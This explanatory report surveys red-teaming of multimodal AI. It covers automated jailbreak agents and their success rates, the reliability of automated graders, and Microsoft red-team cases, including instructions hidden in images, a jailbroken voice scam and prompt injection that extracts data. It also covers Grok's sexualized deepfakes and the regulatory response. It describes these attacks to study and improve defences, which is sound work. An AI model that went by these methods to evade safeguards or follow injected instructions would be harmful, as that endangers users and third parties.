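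White Circle guesses that newer models did worse because more capable models may be better at following odd instructions, or because companies may have put more effort into abilities than into safeguards. Liu and colleagues also suspected the first explanation for models that take video as input. There is no evidence yet for either guess. OpenAI didn't respond when the news site Ars Technica asked about the results, according to Infobae.

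Denis Shilov, the founder of White Circle, wants governments to require independent tests, because the companies that build these systems also set the standard and grade them. As a security company, White Circle has an interest in such a requirement, but the two Flare results support his point. Dmitrii Kharlapenko, one of the RISE researchers, says there are no agreed minimum standards for testing image generators. A standard would at least have to specify how many images to generate per prompt, who or what grades them, and whether the attacker may adapt. OpenAI and White Circle made different choices on all three.

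## Automated attackers and automated graders

RISE and MM-Plan adapt to their target instead of working through a fixed list of prompts. Most automated attackers do this with the same basic loop:

1. An attacking model, usually a language model, receives a harmful goal and proposes an attempt.
2. Tools turn the proposal into something the target accepts, such as a picture, a recording or a series of messages.
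3. The target answers.
4. A grader scores the answer, for example from 1 (harmless) to 5.
5. The attacking model uses the score, and often the answer itself, to revise its attempt. It stops when the score is high enough or its budget runs out.

Microsoft's red team offers PyRIT, a free toolkit for building such loops. Its interchangeable parts alter prompts, send them to a target and score the results, so a small company doesn't have to write these parts itself.

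Automation matters more when an attack can take many forms. In a text chat, a tester mostly varies the wording. With images, the tester can also present the same request as a diagram, a fake screenshot or a scrambled photograph, or spread it over several turns. The attacker ARMS has 17 attack tools, and the test set built with it covers 51 categories of harm. That makes 867 combinations of tool and harm, or 14,739 if the attacker uses two tools in a row. A team working by hand can't try them all, let alone repeat them after every update.

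### ARMS, TreeTeaming and STARE

In *ARMS*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an agent, running on GPT-4o, that attacks models that accept both images and text. It has five types of tools, which hide a request in an image of an ordinary document, turn text into an image, escalate over several turns, misdirect the target's reasoning, or distort the image. The agent can apply several tools before it sends anything to the target.

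Automated attackers tend to find one trick that works and repeat it. To prevent this, ARMS stores attacks in a grid, sorted by kind of harm and by tool. Each cell holds only the most successful attack for that combination, so one tool can't fill the memory. The agent mostly experiments at first and later builds on the stored attacks.

The table shows scores on 60 harmful requests from the public StrongREJECT set. X-Teaming is an earlier automated attacker that uses only text.

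| Target | Simply asking | FigStep | X-Teaming | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 1.7% | 57.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.3% | 3.3% | 72.1% | 95.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 1.7% | 86.5% | 93.1% |
| InternVL3-38B | 3.1% | 10.8% | 82.7% | 98.5% |

On this test set, Chen and colleagues report the grader's average score, which counts a partly harmful answer in part, so these figures are not quite attack success rates. In a separate breakdown for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 78.3% of the attacks got the top score.

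ARMS scored 95.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with all its tools and 88.5% with only its text tools, so pictures account for only a small part of the result. Combining tools mattered more. Trying every tool separately on each request and keeping the best result gave 84.0%.

To measure how varied the attacks were, the researchers used CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into vectors. For two attacks *x* and *y*, they define

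diversity = 1 − cos(CLIP(*x*), CLIP(*y*))

Two attacks with identical vectors score 0. The average was 0.423 for ARMS, 0.216 for X-Teaming and 0.205 for FigStep. The comparison with X-Teaming is not quite fair, because its attacks have no pictures, so their vectors have no picture part. The measure also shows how different the attacks look rather than how many different weaknesses they exploit.

ARMS starts with tools that people designed, while *TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) is meant to invent its own strategies. A language model starts from a single example and grows a tree, with broad ideas as branches and specific strategies as leaves. At each step, it either improves a strategy that is working or adds a new one. A second model carries out the strategy with 11 image tools, and a third discards attempts that don't match the strategy.

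On 500 harmful questions, TreeTeaming succeeded 89.5% of the time on average across 12 models, with 87.6% against GPT-4o and 61.6% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Replacing the tree with a plain list of strategies lowered the rate against GPT-4o to 71.8% and made the strategies more alike.

TreeTeaming produced more varied images than Trust-VLM, an earlier automated attacker (0.641 against 0.500), but slightly less varied text (0.83 against 0.88). Li and colleagues also compared its 15 strategies with 15 published attacks, using vectors of their written descriptions. TreeTeaming's strategies were about 7% more spread out, which is a small margin, but the program had started from one example.

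*STARE* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes an image generator part of the attacker. The target model receives a picture and the start of a sentence and has to continue the sentence. The attack succeeds if a text classifier rates the continuation as toxic. STARE edits the opening words and trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, to draw pictures that lead to more toxic continuations.

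The opening words alone led the open-weight model LLaVA to produce toxic text 5.2% of the time, and adding an ordinary generated picture raised this to 11.2%. The best outside method reached 18.6%, and STARE reached 31.4%. STARE still reached 25.6% without the text editing, so most of the gain came from the pictures. The attacks also worked on models that STARE had not trained against, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.0% at best) and GPT-5.4 (13.6%).

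These rates are lower than those of ARMS and TreeTeaming, but the harms differ, since these attacks elicit insulting sentences rather than dangerous instructions. Mao and colleagues also measured how well each picture matched its prompt, which checks realism but not variety.

STARE also showed when harm enters a picture. An image generator starts from random noise and refines it in steps, settling the content first and the details later. Disabling the early steps cut threats by 58% and attacks on people's identity by 62% but barely affected insults. Disabling the late steps cut insults by 35% and obscenity by 33% but left threats and identity attacks almost unchanged. A company that runs an image generator could use this to decide when to check a picture, but it can't check pictures that attackers generate on their own computers.

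Automated attacks on audio models came later. *ARENA* (August 2026) describes an automated attack loop for models that take audio input. According to the paper, earlier automated methods had focused on text or visual outputs, while safety research on audio models had used fixed sets of attacks.

### The search before GPT-5.6

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, on automated red-teaming before it released GPT-5.6. That is about a month of computing on 1,000 A100 chips.

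The search looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of computer security tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak did not make the model less capable. With the safeguards on, an attacker could solve 10.0%, and after OpenAI strengthened them, 0%. Counting solved tasks is a better measure than a grader's opinion of an answer, because the attacker has to complete the task.

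OpenAI does not mention images, audio or video in its account of the search, and the published test involved only security tasks. The 700,000 hours are therefore not evidence that GPT-5.6 resists attacks through those modalities.

The 0% also applies to only one attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. Its testers had help that a real attacker would lack, such as access to the safety monitor's reasoning. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the institute's testing was automated, so this result doesn't show whether people or programs are better at finding jailbreaks.

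In August, OpenAI added tests using GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find new attacks by having it compete against defending models. GPT-Red is strongest at prompt injection.

### How a grader misleads the search

A grader's mistakes do more damage in a loop than in a single test because each score steers the attacker's next attempt. If the grader wrongly flags a type of harmless answer, the attacker learns to elicit more answers of that type. If the grader misses a type of harm, the attacker gets no reward for causing it and tries something else, so the company never learns of the problem.

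Repeated tries raise the chance of a false success as well as a real one. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 30 independent tries at one request have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false success.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured the errors of automated graders on text. The researchers ran five common attacks on four open-weight models, used an automated grader to pick out answers that seemed harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. People judged only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other graders did little better than chance on average.

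That set is unusually hard because it leaves out the plain refusals that almost any grader gets right. The grader in *RedDarwin* (2026), which describes an automated text attacker, agreed with one person on 95 of 100 sampled answers and with another on 96. But *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between different graders' verdicts on the same answers, and warns against treating the success rate measured by any single grader as the truth.

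The choice of grader can also change how well an attacker does. On requests that violate the EU AI Act, ARMS succeeded against GPT-4o 76.9% of the time with GPT-4o as the grader and 100% with OpenAI's o3-mini. Chen and colleagues think o3-mini's scores guide the attacker better. When both models graded attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured success rates were almost the same (76.9% and 78.5%), so o3-mini is probably not just more lenient. But the attacker may also have learned which answers o3-mini scores too highly. People would have to read the final answers to find out.

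### Grading pictures, video and sound

When a model takes in a picture and returns text, the grader mostly judges text and agrees with people fairly often. Li and colleagues compared two graders with three people on 200 answers and found the graders 91% and 94% accurate. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched human safety judgments on 89.7% of 300 conversations with images. Agreement was slightly lower on generated pictures in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), where GPT-4.1-mini agreed with a panel of three experts on 84% to 88% of 120 cases.

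A grader that agrees with people about 90% of the time can still give a very wrong attack success rate when harm is rare. In *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026), the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrongly flagged 8.9% of the safe answers and missed 7.9% of the unsafe ones. These errors nearly canceled out because 64% of the answers were unsafe. The grader counted 233 successful attacks, close to the 240 that people counted.

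On a safer model they would not cancel. If only 1% of answers were unsafe, the same grader would flag

0.01 × 0.921 + 0.99 × 0.089 ≈ 9.7%

of them, almost ten times the true rate. Something similar happened in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). On harmless prompts, automated graders flagged 352 answers as harmful, about 7.8 times as many as people did. Most of the flagged answers were ordinary help with an ordinary request.

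Video is harder to grade because models see only a sample of frames, which can be far apart. In an example from *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025), 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video are 8 seconds apart. The five models tested often failed to mention harmful content even when it was visible throughout. A grader built on such a model would have the same weakness.

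*VMDT* (2025) used an automated grader to judge generated videos from their frames. Two researchers reviewed 435 of its verdicts and agreed with 85.5% of them on average, though seeing the grader's verdicts may have made them more inclined to agree.

Agreement was lower when the output had both sound and pictures. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) had models from Alibaba, Google and ByteDance grade 32,592 generated clips. All three gave the same verdict on only 62.3% of them. Human reviewers found that the graders missed harm that depended on sound and picture together, as well as harmful text and symbols within frames. The researchers replaced the automated grades with the majority vote of three experts.

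These misses matter especially when the grader is similar to the target. A model that doesn't recognize a harmful combination of sound and picture may fail to refuse it as a target and then fail to flag it as a grader, and the test would wrongly record the answer as safe. In the ARMS experiments, GPT-4o was the attacker, the usual grader and one of the targets. A grader from another company helps only if it recognizes harms that the target misses.

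With speech, the grader can read a transcript, as in most of OpenAI's voice tests, or listen to the recording. Listening doesn't reliably recover what a transcript leaves out, such as tone and background sounds. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), automated graters agreed with people much more when they read transcripts with notes about these cues than when they listened to the recordings. On recordings, the correlation with human judgments of the cues was as low as 0.10 for GPT-4o Realtime and 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 0 means no relationship.

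One explanation, from *ParaS2S* (2025), is that audio models tend to guess how something was said from the words. A grader that does this would label a sad sentence as sad even if the speaker was laughing. The researchers trained their own grader on the same sentences spoken in different styles, so the words alone didn't reveal the style. People can pick up on these differences. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026), five listeners chose the reply that suited the speaker's voice 88% to 92% of the time.

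Automated grading of speech can work when the grader only has to judge the content of the answer. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) compared three language models with three people, and the safety scores they gave each voice model differed by at most 5.5 points. At least one of the graders, DeepSeek-V3, reads only text. Such a grader can check whether a reply takes account of a child's voice if someone tells it the speaker is a child, but it can't check how the reply sounds.

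### Where people are still needed

An automated grader checks only for the harms listed in its instructions, so people have to notice new harms first. OpenAI's testers found GPT-4o copying a user's voice because they were talking to it, and judging whether an infographic would help a novice required a bioweapons expert.

People also disagree about harm, and a single grader's score doesn't show this. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collects ratings of generated images from people in 30 demographic groups, defined by combinations of traits such as gender, generation and ethnicity. It also tests language models instructed to rate images from each group's perspective. Checking whether such a model is right still requires ratings from real members of the group.

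Human grading is slow. Three experts rated all 32,592 clips in *Multi2AV-Safety*, making 97,776 judgments. At one minute each, that is about 1,630 hours, or 40 weeks of full-time work for one person, and graders would have to repeat it for a new version of the model.

Automated attackers are most useful for this kind of repetition, provided they make new attacks each time. When Li and colleagues sent GPT-4o unchanged attacks that TreeTeaming had made for the open model DeepSeek-VL, 18.8% succeeded. When TreeTeaming used the same strategies to make new attacks for GPT-4o, 81.6% succeeded.

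A hand-designed attack can still beat an automated one on a particular target. In Li and colleagues' tests, a published method called MML succeeded against GPT-4o 97.8% of the time, ten percentage points more than TreeTeaming. But it failed completely on two weaker models, which couldn't decode its altered pictures. The ARMS, TreeTeaming and STARE studies mainly compare their methods with other attack methods, not with human testers given the same time and budget, so these comparisons can't show whether the automated methods or the human testers would find more.

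Automated attacks also produce enough examples to train a model on. Chen and colleagues trained InternVL3-38B on attacks that ARMS found, paired with refusals. On StrongREJECT, X-Teaming's score against the model fell from 82.7% to 17.3%. The score for ARMS, which could adapt to the retrained model, fell only from 98.5% to 69.6%. The model did about as well as before on two tests of ability and 3.5 points worse on a third, but those tests don't measure over-refusal.

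## Testing the same model in different products

A product built on a well-tested model can still be unsafe, because each product has its own model instructions, filters, data, tools, users and ways of distributing the output.

The same model can run in a chat app, in another company's product and in an office assistant. In a chat app, the model's developer writes the instructions, runs the filters and can ban an account, and each answer appears on one person's screen. When another company uses the model through the developer's API, that company writes the instructions and decides where the answers go. The developer may see only the company's account, not the thousands of people who use its product. An office assistant reads an employee's email and files, and may be able to send messages in the employee's name.

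Suppose tests show that the model follows instructions hidden in a document 1% of the time in both products. In the chat app, the usual result is a strange answer. With the office assistant, an attacker can email hidden instructions to all 1,000 employees of a firm. If each employee asks the assistant to summarize the message, about 10 assistants will follow the instructions, and each can open its user's files.

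Products also change after testing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a system that passed its red-team tests may fail after a model upgrade, a new tool or an edited prompt. It recommends that testers record each tool call and message as well as the final answer. Otherwise, they could approve a good summary from the office assistant without noticing that it had also forwarded a confidential file.

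### How Microsoft's red team describes a target

Microsoft's red team had completed more than 80 exercises on over 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues sort these products into models, which customers usually access through a cloud service, and systems, which are assistants, plugins and other applications built with models. In 2021 the team mainly looked for ordinary software vulnerabilities. After Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023, more of its products connected language models to databases and other software, and the team increasingly tested for harmful content too.

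The team describes every finding in five parts: the system, the actor (an attacker or an ordinary user), the methods, the weakness that let them work, and the impact. Separating the weakness from the impact is useful because one weakness can cause several kinds of damage and may need more than one fix. Two of the published cases look like this:

| | Image case | Voice scam case |
|---|---|---|
| System | A model that reads images and text | A leading language model |
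| Actor | A user seeking illegal content | A scammer |
| Method | Write the harmful instructions on an image | Jailbreak the model, then connect it to speech programs |
| Weakness | Insufficient safety training | Insufficient safety training |
| Impact | The model produces illegal content | A victim loses money or has their identity stolen |

In the image case, the model usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the instructions were in the picture. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't name the model or give success rates. Derner and Batistič found almost no such difference in English on the three models they tested, so the result may not apply to other models. The testers sent the image directly to the model, so the case doesn't show whether an application that filters text in pictures would have stopped the attack.

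The voice scam case depends much more on the surrounding system. The testers assured the model that nobody would be harmed and told it about persuasion tactics. They then connected it to two ordinary products, one that transcribes speech and one that speaks in a chosen tone, so that it could hold a conversation with a victim. With only a jailbroken chatbot, a scammer would still have to read the script aloud, but the assembled system can make the call itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a proof of concept and don't report how many people it would fool.

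Another exercise was possible only because the model was part of an application with internal functions and private user data. The testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the functions. They then used another injection to make the model write a script that ran those functions and extracted the data.

Some vulnerabilities come entirely from the product around the model. Outside researchers found that someone intercepting encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot could partly reconstruct them from the lengths of the tokens. Safety training would not fix this, because the leak is in how the service transmits data.

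The team decides what to test based on what a system can do and where people will use it. A small model that can't read base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, doesn't need testing against requests hidden in base64. A model that helps people write stories needs much more testing if a hospital starts using it to summarize patient records.

These cases explain the method well, but they are weak evidence about how safe Microsoft's products are. The company chose these five examples from more than 80 exercises, gave no success rates, and left most of the products unnamed.

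### Grok's image editing on X

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, now called SpaceXAI, which belongs to the same group as X Corp., the company that runs the social network X. In the winter of 2025–26, people used Grok to make huge numbers of sexualized deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. The most detailed official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the report of an investigation into both companies under Canadian privacy law. It distinguishes three ways of reaching Grok:

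| | Run by | Who can see the images | When xAI says it blocked sexualized deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| @Grok, an account that replies in threads on X | xAI | Everyone who can see the thread | January 8, 2026 |
| Grok on X, a chatbot inside the network | X Corp. | The user and anyone with the link | January 14, 2026 |
| Standalone Grok, an app and website | xAI | The user and anyone with the link | January 14, 2026 |

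@Grok could create images from March 2025 and edit them from about a month later. In July, xAI gave all three versions a new image model, Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a person's face recognizable. On December 23 and 24, an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. The button took users to the standalone website, where they could alter the picture, then download it or post it on X. Over the next few days, users began getting @Grok to produce sexualized deepfakes by replacing explicit words with innocent ones.

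The commissioner's timeline shows no new image model between July and December. A test of the model in July could have found that it would make these images, but not how many people would ask for them, whose photos they would use or who would see the results. The button probably made image editing popular, but it can't explain all of the abuse, because it led to the standalone website and most of the reported abuse happened through @Grok, which made the results public.

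@Grok published its pictures by default. A stranger could reply to a woman's holiday photo with a request, and the altered picture would appear in the same thread, where her friends could see it. The stranger didn't have to save or upload the photo, or post the result.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, including more than 23,000 of children. That is roughly 11,000 an hour. Other reports put the total at 1.8 million and the rate at over 6,000 an hour. The commissioner took no position on the total but concluded that such images were present, and the companies did not deny it.

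#### What the risk assessments left out

xAI had carried out a privacy assessment of Grok in general, but not of @Grok. It argued that the account was merely "an alternative means of access" to services it already offered. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed, because an image from @Grok goes to everyone who can see the thread. xAI had made the mistake of treating a new product as a model it had already assessed.

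The assessment did mention that someone could use Grok to make images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Besides its existing safeguards, xAI relied on limiting requests from people who weren't logged in. It rated the occasional production of sexualized deepfakes as a low risk and did not consider that large numbers of users might make them. Limiting anonymous requests does little to stop users who are willing to log in.

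X Corp.'s assessment covered only the previous image model until March 2026, when the company added Grok Imagine after the scandal. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, also found that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced under EU law assessed Grok. Written risk assessments often determine what a red team looks at, though they are not red-teaming themselves.

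xAI told the commissioner that it had filters on inputs and outputs, including some that looked for particular words such as "child". Filters like that are easy to get around with innocent wording, as Mindgard also found with ChatGPT's images.

#### What the company fixed, and where

On January 8, xAI stopped @Grok from producing sexualized deepfakes and limited image generation through the account to paying subscribers. It told the commissioner that on January 14 it had extended the block to the other two versions. X's public announcement that day was narrower. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes X's safety team as saying that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, and that it was blocking users of the account and of Grok on X from generating such images where they are illegal. The quoted passages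 don't mention the standalone app.

Reuters then ran a test, described in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Nine reporters gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked it to show them in sexualized or humiliating poses. In mid-January, it did so for 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. In late January, it complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%). Reuters couldn't tell whether Grok had changed. If it hadn't, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

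Because of the fix, the public @Grok account was by then producing far fewer of these images, but the chatbot was still complying with most requests. Anyone who had checked only the public account would have thought the problem was largely over.

The way xAI deployed Grok was only part of the problem. Reuters sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all of them refused. Publishing the images in threads spread them and made the humiliation so public, but Grok made them in the first place because its safeguards were weak. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the test provides no evidence about those requests.

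#### What regulators found

The Canadian commissioner concluded in June 2026 that both companies had broken privacy law. They had no valid consent from the people in the pictures, and no reasonable person would consider it appropriate to generate and share sexualized deepfakes without that consent. The commissioner rejected the companies' argument that users were primarily responsible for what they generated, because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially.

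The commissioner also found the response too slow, because the companies started their crisis procedure on December 28 but took more than ten days to introduce the main technical blocks. X Corp. reported that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok", but it was unclear what number had been halved. xAI provided no figures on how well its measures worked in the standalone version.

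The commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could prove that their safeguards worked. The companies refused, but agreed to provide a yearly independent audit of all three versions, with statistics on how well the safeguards work. These audits, which the companies have yet to produce, would allow a comparison between the versions that was missing in January.

In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into X on January 12. As of its October 14 update, Ofcom had not decided whether X had broken the law. It could not investigate image creation in the standalone version of Grok because of gaps in how Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots. The same image could therefore fall inside or outside the investigation, depending on which version of Grok the user opened.

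The EU's investigation began on January 26. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), one question is whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions to its network. The investigation was still open in early December.

### Should researchers test products instead of models?

*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) argues that red-teaming research has the wrong priorities. It recommends that researchers test against clear safety specifications for a product before they test for abstract social biases or ethical principles, and that they study what real attackers are likely to do. It also recommends testing whole systems, because deployment creates new threats and new defenses, such as detecting and banning malicious users.

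The Grok case supports much of this. A tester can check the specification "Nobody can use Grok to make a sexualized picture of a real person without that person's consent." The realistic attacker was an ordinary user with someone else's photo, who needed no mathematics or access to the model's internals. X Corp. also had defenses outside the model, since it could remove posts and suspend accounts. A product-level test could have measured how quickly it did so and how many people saw each picture first.

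A specification can also be too narrow. xAI's rules already prohibited showing people "in a pornographic manner", but a tester who took those words literally might have approved a picture of a shy colleague in a bikini, even though it would have humiliated that person.

Some harms don't involve an attacker or an obvious specification either. Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias by asking for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without stating their gender. They generated 50 images per prompt and labeled them by hand. If half of the images show women, the 95% margin of error is

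1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points either way. That is enough to detect a generator that nearly always draws women as secretaries, but not a slight bias. Few companies would write a specification for the right proportion, but the bias still affects users who never intended any harm.

The best argument against the roadmap is that product tests are hard to compare and hard for outsiders to run. A product's result depends on the model, the instructions, the filters and the users' settings, and the company can change any of them without telling anyone. That is why Reuters couldn't explain Grok's lower rate in late January. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes that limits on access and transparency often make safety testing less effective.

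Testing the model also takes less work than testing each product. If 500 companies build products on one model, a weakness in that model concerns all of them, and nobody is going to red-team all 500 products properly. Some safety training carries over to new settings. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, and its red team found that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The team cautions that languages with less training data need more study.

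These are good reasons for academics to keep testing models, but they don't excuse the companies, which have full access to their own products. A company can run the same attacks on the bare model and on each product to see what each layer contributes. OpenAI did something similar when it measured the prompt check and the image check separately for Images 2.0.

Outsiders can also do more than the objection suggests. Nine reporters with 98 prompts and no special access found a large difference between Grok and three competitors. They couldn't explain it, but the result is still useful to a parent or to a customer choosing between the four chatbots.

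### Health, children's products and finance

The field in which people use a product determines what counts as a failure and who is qualified to recognize one. An assistant that summarizes patient records can endanger someone by leaving out an allergy. A filter for hate speech or violence wouldn't detect the omission, but a doctor who compared the summary with the record would.

In a documented mental health exercise by Microsoft, testers posed as people in distress and held long conversations with the AI. The length matters because a reply that sounds kind by itself can be dangerous after ten messages about hopelessness.

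Testers without training may not know whether a reply would help or hurt, so Microsoft's team was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines. These describe scenarios for the testers, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and list possible harms to the user by severity. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI graders work well for simple judgments, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialized fields like medicine. They don't report how often the chatbots failed, so the exercise is mainly useful as a template for other tests.

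For children's products, testers have to check who can access the product as well as what the model outputs. While investigating X, Ofcom found that accounts not verified as belonging to adults could sometimes reach pornography that was supposed to be behind an age check. X has since changed this. Testing a model can't reveal this gap, because the age check is outside the model.

SpaceXAI also agreed to stop people with British internet addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornography with standalone Grok's image tools. It restricted its companion chatbots, including one called Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. Red-teamers should test these restrictions as a curious 13-year-old would, by opening a link from a friend or using a VPN to appear to be in another country.

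Children can also be harmed by a product they have never used. Vergnolle found that X's risk reports treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of age checks and access, and rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. But a perfect age check wouldn't protect a girl whose classmate uploads her photo. A test plan for children's safety therefore has to cover children who appear in images as well as those who use the product.

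In finance, attackers are often after money, and a reply that looks ordinary can be a failure. A tester might try to get a bank's assistant to reveal another customer's balance, approve a refund or promise a return on an investment. Testers can check the first two against the bank's records, but judging the third may require someone who knows the rules on financial advice. In the voice scam that Microsoft's team built, the criminal uses a model to call the customer, without involving the bank's assistant.

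Companies in regulated fields must also be able to show what they did. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends turning some of the successful attacks into repeatable tests, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 3. The company can include records of the attacks and fixes in its safety arguments and in its risk register, its running list of known dangers. An inspector could then check whether a problem found in March was still there in June, which Canada's commissioner could not do for standalone Grok.

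## Who does the testing and what access they get

A red team's findings depend on who is on the team and what access the company gives them. Someone with an ordinary account can test only the finished product. With the company's help, a tester can also switch off filters one at a time, attack a version of the model that refuses almost nothing, or read the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations. The company usually sees all the results and decides how much to publish.

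### Teams inside the company

Microsoft has a single AI Red Team for the whole company. It tests models and finished products, including some that handle images, video and speech, and passes its findings to the product teams. Its members can apply what they learn from breaking one assistant to the next, and product groups don't each need their own red team. But one team can't test everything, so it has to choose its targets, and outsiders see only the cases it publishes.

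Google relies on specialists outside the groups that build its models. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), its Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and agents. The team works without a fixed script and looks for failures that standard tests would miss. Automated attackers then search for failures more systematically.

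Google's figure of 350 exercises is hard to interpret because Google doesn't break it down. Most of the exercises could have tested only text, for example. Google also doesn't report how long the exercises lasted, or how many led to a fix or delayed a launch.

A second group, the Novel AI Testing team, tests new kinds of products, such as advanced agents and a feature that connects Gemini to a user's own data. Testing an agent on the live internet could harm real websites and break the law, so Google built a closed imitation of the internet where agents face realistic attacks over many steps. Google is also adding "Buddy Agents", programs that record what the tested agent does and check it against the rules in real time.

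These teams are independent of the developers but not of the company. Google's own review forums decide whether a model or product is ready to launch. The public gets its information mostly from model cards, and the cards for Google's recent audio models describe the red-teaming in a single stock phrase.

### Outside experts under contract

Since 2023, OpenAI has run a Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts whom it pays to work on particular projects, often under confidentiality agreements. Ahmad and colleagues credit outside testers with finding the voice copying in GPT-4o and "visual synonyms" that could get past an image generator's safeguards. A visual synonym describes something that looks like a forbidden thing without naming the forbidden thing.

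OpenAI gave the GPT-4o testers more access as the model neared release, until they were using live audio and video in the phone app. ControlPlane, a security company, reports that the testers came from 29 countries.

Google hires specialist firms, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, to assess its most capable models. These firms assess severe risks such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but Google doesn't say whether they tested images, speech or video.

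Contractors may find it hard to be blunt with a company that pays them and controls their access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and AI companies, possible conflicts of interest, and a lack of uniform rules. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. They have until December 31 to hire one, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

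An auditor could compare a company's private test results with its public claims, which most contracted testers can't do. But better access won't fix weak tests. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results apply outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that each step from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds more sources of variation.

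### University partners

Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance on July 27, 2026, in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, a post by Siva Kumar, who leads its AI Red Team. The alliance funds 18 university labs on six continents and includes a network of specialists in particular languages, regions and technical fields who can join Microsoft's own exercises.

The university money comes as unrestricted gifts, so Microsoft doesn't choose the research questions or require any particular result. The labs are freer than contractors to publish findings that embarrass the company, although a lab that hopes for another gift may be cautious. The gifts are also small. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000, which wouldn't pay a full-time researcher in New York for a year. If all 18 labs received the same amount, the total would be $450,000.

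Microsoft doesn't specify what access to its systems comes with a gift. Without special access, a lab can study open-weight models in depth but can test Microsoft's products only as a customer would. The specialists in the second part of the alliance will probably get more access, because they will work alongside the red team.

Microsoft's announcement lists cybersecurity, misuse, alignment failures and harms in many languages, but not images, speech or video. The NYU group works on language models. Some of the remaining labs may study other modalities, since they can choose how to spend the money.

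### Government institutes

The deepest access that any company has described in detail went to the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains how the institute attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May 2025. OpenAI gave the testers:

- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards,
- versions of the models with some of their guardrails removed,
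- its internal policy on biological misuse,
- the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations.

OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the institute could attack the others separately, and it stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week. When the institute found a weakness, OpenAI made a change and the institute attacked again.

The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned simple configuration mistakes that let harmful material in or out of the product unchecked, which testing the model alone would not have revealed. By the end, universal jailbreaks required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. OpenAI argues that its monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker and led to a ban.

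That argument is reasonable for one attacker with one account. But because bans were off, the exercise didn't measure how quickly they take effect or whether an attacker could spread the work over many accounts.

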